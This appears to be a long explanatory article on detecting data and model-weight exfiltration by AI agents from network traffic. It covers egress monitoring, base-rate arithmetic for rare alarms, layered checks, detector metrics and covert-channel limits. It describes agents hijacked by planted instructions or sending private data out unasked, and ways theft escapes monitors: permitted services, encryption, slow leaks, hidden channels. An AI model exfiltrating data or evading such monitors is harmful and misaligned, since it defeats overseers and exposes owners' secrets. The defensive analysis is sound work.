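# Detecting data and model-weight exfiltration by AI agents from network traffic when real attempts are rare

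## Exfiltration, egress monitoring and the terms used to judge a detector

Exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of data out of a computer system or an organisation. Egress monitoring means watching the traffic that leaves a network for signs of exfiltration. Companies and governments did this long before AI, to catch malware and employees who copied files without permission. They now use the same tools to monitor AI agents, which are AI models that work over many steps using tools such as a shell, a browser or an API (a programming interface to another service). An agent working inside a company may have access to customer records or source code, and one inside an AI developer may also have access to model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the American research institute RAND, describes weights as "the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI". In practice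 they are a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

Detection is difficult in large part because real attempts are rare. Legitimate traffic is so much more common that even a detector that rarely errs can produce mostly false alarms.

### What counts as exfiltration

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines exfiltration as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, uses the same wording. Because the definition depends on authorization, the same upload of the same file can be either an approved backup or exfiltration, and no field in a network packet records whether anyone approved it.

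Other definitions assume an adversary who is trying to steal data. One comes from MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques. MITRE's *Exfiltration*, the counterpart for AI systems, adds AI artifacts and information about the AI system to what the adversary might steal. NIST's guidance on prevention, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Prevent Exfiltration*, covers unintentional exfiltration as well as intentional. A definition for agents needs to be this broad, because an agent can send data out in three different situations.

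In the simplest case, an intruder or a dishonest employee tells the agent to collect files and send them somewhere, using it much as they would use a script.

An attacker can also trick an agent by planting instructions in a web page, email or document, which the agent reads during legitimate work and then follows. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, calls this "Agent Goal Hijack", and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* puts it first in its summary of agent risks. *Prevent data exfiltration*, from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, gives the example of an attacker who redirects an agent so that it sends training data to an outside address. The user who started the agent has done nothing wrong and may not notice the attack.

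Even when there is no attack, an agent can send data out unasked and without permission while pursuing its task. For example, a coding agent that cannot fix an error might post a private log file to a public forum to get help.

These may look identical in network traffic, but they differ in what other evidence could expose them. A list of known criminal addresses can help catch a thief who reuses equipment, but not an agent that picks an ordinary public website by itself. The transcript, which is the log of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results in one run, may contain the dishonest order or the planted text. If the agent acted unasked, the transcript contains only the agent's own steps.

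Model weights can also be stolen without an AI agent. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken control of an inference server, a machine that holds model weights and answers users' requests, and leaks the weights inside replies that look normal. The replies then serve as a covert channel, a path used to send information it was not meant to carry.

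### What a monitor at the boundary records

FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection* sets out NIST's standard boundary control for cloud services sold to the US government. The control requires organisations to monitor and control communications at a system's external interfaces. The information they collect depends on the equipment and comes in layers.

The least detailed layer is the flow record, which summarizes a connection without its content. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for these records, defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during a time interval and share certain properties. Traditionally, these properties are the source and destination addresses, the port number at each end, and the transport protocol. A record also includes measurements such as the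 total number of bytes. An analyst can therefore learn that one machine sent 40 megabytes to a certain address between 14:02 and 14:05, but not whether the data was holiday photographs or payroll records.

Before a machine connects to a website, it usually asks a resolver, a kind of directory server, for the numerical address behind the domain name. The resolver can log these lookups, which adds domain names to the monitoring data. Lookups need separate monitoring. AWS warns that queries through its resolver do not pass through the network path that its firewall inspects, and that attackers have used lookups to carry data out.

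A proxy is a server that makes web requests on behalf of the machines behind it. Its log can show which page or endpoint a machine requested and whether the request fetched or sent data. For encrypted web traffic, the organisation generally has to decrypt the connection to get that level of detail. Some organisations have their firewall decrypt the connection, inspect the content and encrypt it again before passing it on. A monitor at the boundary needs this decrypted content to compare what is leaving with what should stay inside.

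An organisation that does not decrypt its outbound traffic must rely on endpoints, sizes and times. Decrypting the traffic does not reveal a file's contents if the sender encrypted the file beforehand, and MITRE notes that adversaries often compress or encrypt the data they collect. Some transfers never reach the network boundary. MITRE's catalogue includes copying data to a removable drive and moving it between two accounts on the same cloud service. A company that keeps its documents or runs its agents on a vendor's platform can monitor even less, because data that leaks from the vendor's servers travels over the vendor's network.

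Monitoring software on the machine can fill some of these gaps because it can log which process opened which file before any encryption. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007), a summary of NIST's advice, recommends combining network-based and host-based monitoring in most environments.

### Four ways to decide what deserves an alarm

An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations, with all others blocked. It uses no statistics or guesses about intent, and it works the same way for an intruder, a tricked agent and an agent acting on its own initiative. A blocked connection is also a useful signal, because it identifies a machine that tried to reach a destination that isn't permitted. But an allowlist checks only the destination, so it doesn't stop the wrong file from going to a permitted site.

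A volume threshold raises an alarm when a machine or site sends more than a set amount of data in a given time. It needs only flow records, so it works on encrypted traffic, but it can't detect the theft of small secrets. An upload limit enforces a cap instead of only raising an alarm. *Preventing Model Exfiltration with Upload Limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposed such caps for model weights because weights are far larger than most files a defender has to guard.

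Data loss prevention (DLP) tools inspect outgoing content for sensitive material and flag or block it. A typical rule matches the format of a card number, a confidentiality label, or a fingerprint of a known document. Scarfone and Mell (2007), in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, call this technique signature-based detection, in which software compares the current packet or log entry with a list of known patterns. They rate it very effective against known threats and largely ineffective against unknown ones. For example, a rule that looks for an attachment called "freepics.exe" misses "freepics2.exe". The method also doesn't keep track of earlier events, so it misses an attack spread over several events if none of them is a clear sign by itself. For text produced by a language model, Rinberg and colleagues describe two similar filters. One flags surface patterns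 such as long runs of digits, and the other flags text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a reference model assigns low probability. They treat both as a lightweight first defence that a capable attacker could get past.

Anomaly detection builds a profile of normal behaviour over a training period of days or weeks, then raises an alarm when activity departs from it. In Scarfone and Mell's example, web traffic makes up 13% of a network's bandwidth in working hours, and a much higher share triggers an alert. Nobody has to know in advance what an attack looks like, but the method has considerable drawbacks. If malicious activity is already under way during the training period, it becomes part of the profile. A large file transfer that happens once a month may fall outside the training period and later trigger an alarm. Analysts also often struggle to work out why an alarm was raised,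 which makes it slow to confirm or dismiss.

### Why agents are hard to judge

Anomaly detection suits machines with predictable traffic. A database server that sends one backup to one address every night is easy to profile, and any departure from that pattern is significant. An agent's traffic can change much more between sessions. In one session, an agent might read documentation on twenty websites, install software packages, call a paid API and push code to a repository. The next session, under the same account and on the same machine, could share almost none of those destinations. In NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), Scarfone and Mell observed that anomaly-based products often produce many false positives in diverse or dynamic environments, and they were writing about offices. The guide is still NIST's final text. According to a July 2022 planning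 note on its web page, NIST retired a draft revision because the comments on it no longer fitted current technologies or threats. The guide's terms are still useful, but its description of ordinary traffic includes nothing like an agent's.

Allowlists have a different problem. AWS acknowledges that agents often need outside tools and third-party services in normal operation, and advises customers to permit the specific endpoints an agent needs rather than whole categories of site. That is sound advice for an agent with one fixed job, but nobody can write the full list beforehand for a general coding or research agent. Even a short list is likely to include a code repository or a cloud storage service, which can receive stolen files as easily as legitimate ones. MITRE makes the general point that popular web services give an attacker cover, since machines inside the network probably talk to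 them already and firewall rules may allow the traffic.

Network traffic often lacks the evidence needed to decide whether a transfer was theft. For an upload to a permitted repository, that depends on what the upload contained and whether the user wanted it there.

### Small secrets and very large files

What the agent might take matters as much as how it behaves. A password might be twenty bytes. The weights of Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), nearly 80 billion times as much. The file size depends on how precisely each parameter is stored. At two bytes each, 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes, and at half a byte each they would fill 1.4 terabytes. Rinberg and colleagues use one terabyte as a working figure, which is a fair round number for a frontier model.

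A transfer of that size would stand out on most office networks, but less so at a company that serves a model to the public. Rinberg and colleagues point out that hundreds of gigabytes may flow in and out of such a company's data centre every day, so a terabyte is only a few days of ordinary traffic. They also sort leaks by speed. A fast leak finishes before anyone can step in, while one that takes days or weeks gives an incident-response team time to find it. If a leak takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. A detector can therefore be useful even if it never catches anyone, as long as it forces the thief to go slowly enough.

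This does not apply to passwords, because twenty bytes fit in a single packet and slowing the sender down achieves nothing. AI developers can also lose algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model. RAND contrasts these with weights, since they can leak through conversations or a glimpse of a screen. Evidence that a monitor would catch a terabyte of weights leaving the network therefore does not show that it would catch a key or a paragraph of text.

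### Counting alarms and attempts

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions in a month, ten of which contain a real exfiltration attempt, and a detector classifies every session. These numbers are invented, and ten is probably too high.

| | Real attempt | Harmless session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 91 | 100 |
| No alarm | 1 | 9,899 | 9,900 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all examined events that are real attempts, here 10 of 10,000, or 0.1%. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of real attempts that raise an alarm, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The one attempt that raises no alarm is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, here 91 of 9,990, or about 0.9%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attempts, here 9 of 100, or 9%.

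A vendor could truthfully advertise this product as catching 90% of attempts with a false positive rate under 1%, even though 91 of every 100 alarms would be false. Its users would have to triage the alarms, which means sorting those to act on from those to drop. At 15 minutes per alarm, they would spend 25 hours to find nine real cases. The detection rate and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single column of the table, so neither depends on how common attempts are. Precision uses both columns and falls as the base rate falls, and Bayes' theorem gives the exact relationship.

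The company could adjust the detector, which security staff call tuning. Scarfone and Mell warn that in most cases reducing one kind of error increases the other, and that many organisations accept extra false positives to miss fewer attacks. False positives do less harm when an alarm only starts an investigation. AWS advises customers to block traffic only when activity is confirmed or very likely to be harmful, because blocking interrupts work. NIST (2003) ties a false positive rate to a given environment and time frame, so a rate measured on a quiet test network may be of little use to a company with thousands of agents.

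All of these figures depend on the unit of analysis, which is whatever the detector judges, such as a packet, a connection, an agent session or a day of traffic. If each session in the example opens 200 connections and each attempt uses only one of them, there are two million connections and still ten attempts, so the base rate drops from one in 1,000 to one in 200,000. The same false positive rate of 0.9% then produces about 18,000 false alarms in the month instead of 91. Counting by day makes a detector look better. If the ten attempts fall on ten different days of a thirty-day month, a worthless device that raises an alarm every day has a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 33%.

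## What probability theory says about alarms for rare events

The link between precision and the base rate follows from counting. Suppose a detector examines N events. Call the base rate p, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f. Then N × p events are real attempts, and a share d of them raise an alarm, which makes N × p × d true alarms. The other N × (1 − p) events are harmless, and a share f of them raise an alarm as well. Precision is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels out:

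precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. It turns the probability of an alarm given an attempt, which a laboratory can measure, into the probability of an attempt given an alarm, which an analyst needs to know. A version in odds is easier to use by hand:

true alarms : false alarms = [p / (1 − p)] × [d / f]

The ratio d / f depends on the detector, while p / (1 − p) depends on where it is installed. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, the odds of an attempt were 10 to 9,990 before any alarm. The detector's ratio was about 99, so an alarm raised the odds to 9 to 91. If the odds had started at one in a million, an alarm from the same detector would have raised them to only about 1 in 10,000.

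### Axelsson's million audit records

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the standard treatment of rare-event alarms in computer security. It opens with the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive vastly outnumber the sick. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

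Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Each day, its machines write about 1,000,000 audit records (log entries of what users and programs did), and one or two intrusions occur. Each intrusion leaves traces in about ten records, so two intrusions leave traces in 20 records out of a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

Axelsson treats each group of ten records as one event, so the site has 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the figure is 58%. Axelsson therefore put the tolerable false positive rate at around 1 in 100,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms would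 be real even if it caught both intrusions.

Precision depends much less on the detection rate than on the false positive rate. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% adds eight percentage points of precision. With perfect detection, cutting the false positive rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 raises precision from 17% to 66%.

The precision an alarm needs depends on how operators react to false alerts, and Axelsson had little evidence about that. Nobody had run experiments on security staff, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most people have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its alerts are false. Axelsson also assumed two intrusions a day. The limit of 1 in 100,000 depends on both guesses, although the algebra does not.

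Axelsson compared the limit with the few published tests of the time. The anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times too high, and for some systems only one alarm in 1,000 would have been real. A few others, including the best signature-based system, came close to the required performance. Axelsson left open whether those results would hold in the field, but noted that nobody had proved the target unreachable. More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that researchers still had no clear idea how low the false alarm rate had to be.

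The same formula also gives the probability that an event is harmless when a detector raises no alarm. At Axelsson's base rate, that probability is close to 100% for any detector. Even a disconnected detector, which never raises an alarm, would be correct for about 99.998% of events. A long period without alarms is therefore poor evidence that a detector works.

### Ten million agent sessions

An AI provider's base rate may be well below Axelsson's. Suppose its agents run 10 million sessions a month and ten of them contain a real exfiltration attempt. These numbers are invented, although AI developers have begun to publish counts from their own logs. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of attempts and has a false positive rate of 0.1%.

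A detector that catches 9 of 10 real exfiltration attempts in a month and raises about 10,000 false alarms has a precision of 0.09%, or about one real attempt per 1,100 alarms. At 15 minutes per alarm, triage takes 2,500 hours a month, which is full-time work for about sixteen people. Catching all 10 attempts would add one true alarm without reducing the number of false ones.

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector can raise only nine false alarms in 9,999,990 harmless sessions. That is a false positive rate of about 9 in 10 million, roughly 1,100 times lower than 0.1%. In the table, the detection rate stays at 90% and only the false positive rate changes.

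| False positive rate | False alarms a month | True alarms a month | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 9 | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 9 in 10,000,000 | 9 | 9 | 50% |

The table flatters real detectors, because a stricter threshold normally costs some detections too.

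Published evaluations of agent monitors rarely use base rates this low. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They then tested several detectors of their own on recorded agent sessions and calculated precision for lower attack rates. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it would score a random attack higher than a random harmless session 87.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. At 0.1%, its precision was 0.4%. At one attack in a million sessions, the same error rates would give one real attack in about 250,000 alarms.

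A detector's precision can be much lower when the event is rare than on a test set where it is common. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports results for detecting agent failures rather than exfiltration, but the same arithmetic applies. Precision was 97% to 99% on a test set where 87% of the runs were failures. At a false positive rate of 10%, precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did.

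Even at a fixed base rate, precision depends on how hard the harmless sessions are to distinguish from attacks. Abbasi and colleagues' data included some that were difficult to distinguish, called "hard negatives". The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 39% of the hard negatives but only 12% of ordinary harmless sessions. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard negatives.

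### A second check on every alarm

The provider can add a second check that looks only at sessions the detector has flagged, instead of building a detector with a false positive rate of 9 in 10 million. This check might be a language model that reads the transcript. Suppose it passes 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. On average, 8.1 of the 9 true alarms and 100 of the 10,000 false ones remain. Precision rises from 0.09% to 7.5%, and triage by people falls from 2,500 hours to 27, but the provider misses about one more attempt a month. A third check with the same rates would leave 7.3 true alarms and 1 false alarm, for a precision of 88%.

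Adding checks gets around the base-rate problem only if every check makes its mistakes independently. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 false alarms come from legitimate jobs that resemble theft, such as moving a customer's whole database to a new storage provider. The second check still flags half of those and 1% of the rest, so 590 false alarms remain instead of 100, and precision is 1.4%. A third check with the same weakness still leaves about 250 false alarms, where independent checks would have left one. The remaining sessions are the ones that all the checks tend to misclassify, so each additional check of the same kind helps less.

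Abbasi and colleagues' results suggest that this worry is realistic. Three of their detectors, built on different features or models, all flagged hard negatives more often than ordinary harmless sessions. Hard negatives were 27% of the harmless sessions in their test, but at the rates they report for the detector described above, they would make up about 55% of its false alarms. A second check would therefore receive a much more difficult mix than the original test set. The second check's 1% rate has to be measured on flagged sessions, since a rate measured on random sessions will probably be too optimistic.

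Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, worked out the ideal case of two independent detectors, with error rates similar to those of two real systems in a 1998 US military evaluation. One catches 72% of intrusions with 15 false alarms per 100,000 harmless sessions, and the other catches 52% with 100 per 100,000. If the defender acts only when both raise an alarm, false alarms fall to 15 per 100 million harmless sessions, but detection falls to 37%. If either alarm is enough, detection rises to 87% and false alarms to 115 per 100,000. Requiring both alarms across the provider's 10 million sessions would produce about four true alarms and one or two false ones. That would be an excellent result for two mediocre detectors, but it depends entirely on the assumption that they are independent.

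Checks are most likely to be nearly independent when they use different evidence. For example, checks based on a byte count and a transcript can be wrong for different reasons, while two models that read the same transcript may well misjudge the same sentence.

### Choosing what to count

The unit of analysis matters especially for agents because many monitors judge each step, such as a tool call, and flag the whole session if any step looks bad. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines false-alarm risk as the probability that a harmless sequence triggers the monitor at any point.

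The difference between the false alarm rate per call and per session is large for long sessions. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tool calls and errors are independent, a harmless session of 200 calls has a 0.999^200, or 82%, chance of raising no alarm and an 18% chance of raising at least one. To reach a false alarm rate of 9 in 10 million per session, the monitor would need a rate of about 4.5 in a billion per call. Errors within a session are usually not independent, which makes the real figure lower than 18%, but only a test on whole sessions can measure it.

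The precision in Axelsson's example depends on whether alarms are counted per audit record or per intrusion. Suppose the detector judges single records, catches all of the intrusion records, and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. It then flags 20 true records and 10 false ones a day, so two thirds of its alarms are real. But the 20 true records come from only two intrusions, so an analyst who merges them has two real cases and up to ten false ones, and precision per case can be as low as 17%. Axelsson acknowledged this difficulty and thought different detectors and intrusions might need different units. It is also hard to say when a detector has missed an intrusion, since it may need more data before it can find one.

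Larger units can help when an attempt leaves many weak traces. In the odds version of the formula, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds. An alarm from the provider's detector multiplies them by 900, from one in a million to about one in 1,100. A second independent alarm about the same user would raise them to roughly 0.8 to 1, or a probability of 45%. Some methods for finding weights hidden in model output combine evidence from many responses in this way. This doesn't help with a twenty-byte password sent in one packet, because there is no further evidence to combine.

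### Removing harmless events before they raise alarms

The number of false alarms is the number of harmless events multiplied by the false positive rate, so a defender can also reduce false alarms by reducing the number of events. Suppose the provider finds that 9 million of its 10 million sessions never need an outside destination, and blocks outbound connections for all of them. The monitor then checks only the remaining 1 million sessions and, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, raises 1,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

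Precision depends on which sessions the attempts occur in. If all ten occur in sessions that can still send data out, the base rate rises tenfold and precision reaches 0.9%. If they are spread evenly across all sessions, the restriction blocks nine, one remains, and precision stays at 0.09%. The second outcome is better, even though the detector's statistics do not improve. Precision is a poor measure of a restriction because it excludes the attempts that the restriction stopped.

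*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against impersonation, proposes running the check only at high-value decision points, where the effective base rate is higher. For an agent, that might mean examining uploads and ignoring page loads. This works as long as nothing important can leave through the ignored traffic.

Restrictions can also produce alarms that are almost never false. If f is zero in the formula, precision is 100% at any base rate. Ulvila and Gaffney analysed a detector that they assumed would catch 30% of attacks and raise no false alarms. They found that acting on its alarms made sense however rare intrusions were, while their ordinary detectors became useless below a certain base rate. An inference server that should contact only two internal machines is a good place for a rule that raises an alarm on any other connection.

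The same rule produces many more false alarms on a general-purpose agent, which may have good reasons to try an unlisted documentation site. The earlier version of Axelsson's paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), warned designers against any rule with even a remote chance of triggering on harmless activity, including activity that does not yet exist. That condition is hard to meet for agents. The block still works when the alarm is false, but someone then has to triage its alarms like any others.

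### How many harmless sessions a test needs

Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is at most one in a million requires testing about three million harmless sessions without a false alarm. If the true rate is f and the sessions are independent, the probability of no false alarms in n sessions is (1 − f)^n, or about e^(−nf) when f is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this probability is 5%. Setting e^(−nf) = 0.05 gives nf ≈ 3.0, so the bound is about 3/n.

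Showing that the false alarm rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million harmless sessions with no false alarms. Showing that it is below the 9 in 10 million from the provider's example takes 3.3 million. One false alarm during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs 4.7 million sessions to support the one-in-a-million claim.

Abbasi and colleagues' test shows how far a perfect score falls short. One detector, which reads the full text of each session, flagged none of their 825 harmless sessions, and they put the upper bound on its false positive rate at 0.4%. At an attack rate of 2% that is good enough for a precision of at least 77%. With 10 million sessions a month, 0.4% would allow 40,000 false alarms. (They also found that the detector had probably learned templates in the synthetic data, so the real rate in use could be worse than the bound.)

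A large provider can collect 3 million sessions from nine days of its own traffic, while a company with 10,000 sessions a month would need 25 years. The provider doesn't have to label every session, because at such a low base rate nearly all of them are harmless and staff need only investigate the alarms. Both should consider whether their sessions are independent, since 3 million sessions from a hundred scheduled jobs vary far less than 3 million unrelated ones. The bound also doesn't cover new kinds of jobs that start after the sessions were collected.

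Real attempts are too rare to measure a detector's detection rate precisely. If a detector catches nine of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 56% to 99.7%. Testers can narrow this interval by staging attempts, but the result then depends on how closely the staged attempts resemble real ones.

### Measures that include base rates and costs

No single metric is a good tuning target. A detector that raises one correct alarm a year and misses every other attempt has 100% precision. Several researchers have proposed measures that account for the base rate, the costs of errors, or both.

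Ulvila and Gaffney's measure, which restates work that Gaffney and Ulvila published in 2001, is the expected cost per session. They set the cost of responding to a false alarm at 1 and call the cost of failing to respond to an intrusion C. A defender who acts on alarms and trusts silence pays, on average:

expected cost = f × (1 − p) + C × (1 − d) × p

The defender can also ignore all alarms, which costs C × p, or treat every session as an intrusion, which costs 1 − p. The full measure uses the response with the lowest cost at each point. Acting on alarms costs less than ignoring them when C is greater than the number of false alarms per true alarm.

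With C at 500, they found that acting on one detector's alarms was the cheapest policy when the base rate was between 6.7 in 100 million and 7.1 in 1,000. Below that range it was cheaper to ignore the alarms, and above it to respond to everything. In the 1998 evaluation the base rate was 43 intrusions in 660,000 sessions, and the cheapest setting caught 72% of intrusions with 15 false alarms per 100,000 sessions. That works out to only about 24% of alarms being real, but the defender would still lose money by making the detector stricter. Costs alone therefore do not imply Axelsson's requirement that most alarms be real, which comes from a view about human patience.

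The weak point is the cost ratio C. In *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability*, Gu, Fogla and colleagues objected that organisations choose cost figures subjectively and that the ratio may not stay constant as false alarms increase. They proposed measuring intrusion detection capability instead, which is mutual information divided by entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about whether an event is an intrusion, and mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty disappears when the observer learns whether there was an alarm. Intrusion detection capability ranges from 0 for a useless detector to 1 for a perfect one.

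At low base rates, reducing false positives raises this measure more than reducing misses does. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the base rate is 1 in 100,000 and a detector with a false positive rate and a miss rate of 10% each has a capability of 0.14. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% raises capability to 0.31, while cutting the miss rate to 1% raises it only to 0.18.

But a defender can't choose between two detectors on capability alone. In another of their examples, again with a base rate of 1 in 100,000, detector A catches 99% of intrusions with a false positive rate of 0.2%, and detector B catches 70% with a rate of 0.1%. B has the higher precision (0.7% against 0.49%), but A has the higher capability (0.49 against 0.34). Under the cost formula, A is cheaper if a miss costs more than about 345 false alarms. Capability can also look respectable for a detector that would overwhelm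 its operator. The detector in the 10-million-session example scores about 0.40 but raises 1,100 false alarms for each real one.

*A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) proves that maximising capability is the same as minimising an expected cost, with the costs set by the capability formula. In the paper's worked case, from the 1998 evaluation, those costs treat a miss as about 59 times as bad as a false alarm. How to weigh misses against false alarms is still a subjective choice, but the formula fixes it instead of leaving it to the user.

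The usual ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, which makes it hard to see whether a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is much better than 5 in 1,000. Cárdenas and colleagues instead plotted the detection rate against precision, with a separate curve for each plausible base rate. Cárdenas and Baras (2006) named these B-ROC curves in *B-ROC Curves for the Assessment of Classifiers over Imbalanced Data Sets*. The format suits exfiltration because nobody knows the base rate within a factor of ten, and a vendor's single figure hides that uncertainty. Cárdenas and colleagues also pointed out that an intruder can influence the base rate and both error rates, so they recommended comparing detectors by their worst expected cost within a stated range of those rates.

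These measures assume an immediate decision after each alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) analyzes how long a defender should wait after a signal before acting against a user. Its optimal policy comes from dynamic programming, a method for choosing a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, and is difficult to implement. A simpler "myopic" policy behaved similarly in simulations. It also did better than common alternatives, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a set number of signals. Waiting makes sense against a user who will try again or a slow leak of weights, but not if the first transfer contains everything the attacker wanted.

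For daily operation, a false-alarm budget is easier to use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) defines the task as choosing the threshold that catches the most attempts while keeping the false positive rate, for a stated unit, within a set limit. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* also recommends setting the threshold by the number of alarms a team can handle. One analyst with 160 hours a month can check 640 alarms at 15 minutes each. For 10 million sessions, that allows a false positive rate of about 6 in 100,000. It is then useful to ask a vendor how many attempts the product catches at that rate.

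### When low precision is acceptable

A defender might accept many false alarms when looking for exfiltration, since checking an alarm takes little work and a missed theft could be catastrophic. Cárdenas and colleagues allow for this case, giving the example of a government network that cannot tolerate undetected intrusions and has enough staff to sort through the false alarms.

The reply is mostly right about expected cost. If a 15-minute check costs $25, the provider spends about $250,000 a month checking its 10,009 alarms and finds nine attempts, at about $27,800 each. The theft of customer records could easily cost more than that, and the theft of a frontier model's weights certainly would. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, each attempt found would cost only about $280,000. A precision of 0.09%, or even 0.009%, therefore doesn't prove that a monitor wastes money.

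The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise a real attempt when they check an alarm. Fifteen minutes may not be enough to judge an upload to a permitted repository from flow records alone. If reviewers recognise only half of the real cases, the review time per attempt found doubles and more than half of all attempts succeed. Boredom makes this worse, as Axelsson feared, because a reviewer who has closed 1,100 harmless cases since the last real one has learned that closing a case is nearly always correct.

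It also assumes enough reviewers. Alarm volumes in live security operations vary widely, but every team can review only so many. The single analyst with 160 hours, reviewing a random 640 of the original 10,009 alarms, would find a real attempt in roughly every other month. The provider can afford sixteen analysts on these numbers, but it has to hire them.

An alarm that is cheap to check can still be expensive if it triggers a disruptive response. Ulvila and Gaffney count disruption to users as part of the cost of a false alarm. Opening a log costs $25, but suspending a customer's agent mid-job may cost far more, and an automatic block would suspend 10,000 harmless sessions a month. Reviewing alarms after the event avoids that disruption but cannot recover a stolen password, though it may prompt someone to change the password before the thief uses it. Low precision is easiest to accept for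 slow transfers, because a person can review the alarm and still stop most of the data from leaving.

The argument also has an upper limit. A session that raises no alarm still has about a one in 10 million chance of containing an attempt. If a miss costs more than 10 million times as much as a check ($250 million here), checking these sessions too has a lower expected cost than leaving them unchecked, even though the checks would cost $250 million a month. For losses that large, it would be cheaper to stop most sessions from sending data out at all, provided their users can do without it.

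## Theoretical and measured limits on data hidden in ordinary traffic

A detection rate measures how well one detector performed against one set of attempts. Covert-channel researchers study how much data could get past any detector, including by untested methods. They express this as a rate, such as bits per second or kilobytes per day, and whether it is low enough depends on what the thief wants to steal.

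### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Such a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves wrong answers as evidence. A company that lets a vendor's AI agent read its files faces much the same problem.

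Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can later read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, have a proper use but can carry extra information. Covert channels were the rest, such as the program's effect on the load of a shared computer. Later usage counts storage channels as covert too.

Total isolation solves the problem, but Lampson called it impractical because a program that can call on nothing else can do very little. Alternatively, the customer could dictate everything that enters each channel and the operating system could enforce this, which might mean deliberately slowing the program down. If enforcing this was too burdensome and the customer could accept some leakage, he suggested limiting each channel's capacity instead. Restricting a bill's format, for example, could cut its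 capacity to a few bits or tens of bits.

Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. His doubt applies to all the limits below, since each covers only the channels its designers thought of.

### The 1985 limits in bits per second

The US Department of Defense (1985) set numerical guidelines for leakage in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for judging the security of computers that handled classified information. The section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It accepts rates below 1 bit per second in most settings, and recommends that systems be able, where possible, to audit any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

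The table shows how long a thief would need at each rate.

| Rate | 20-byte password | 1-megabyte document | 1 terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per second | 27 minutes | 2.5 years | 2.5 million years |
| 1 bit per second | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 93 days | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits per second | 1.6 seconds | 22 hours | 2,500 years |

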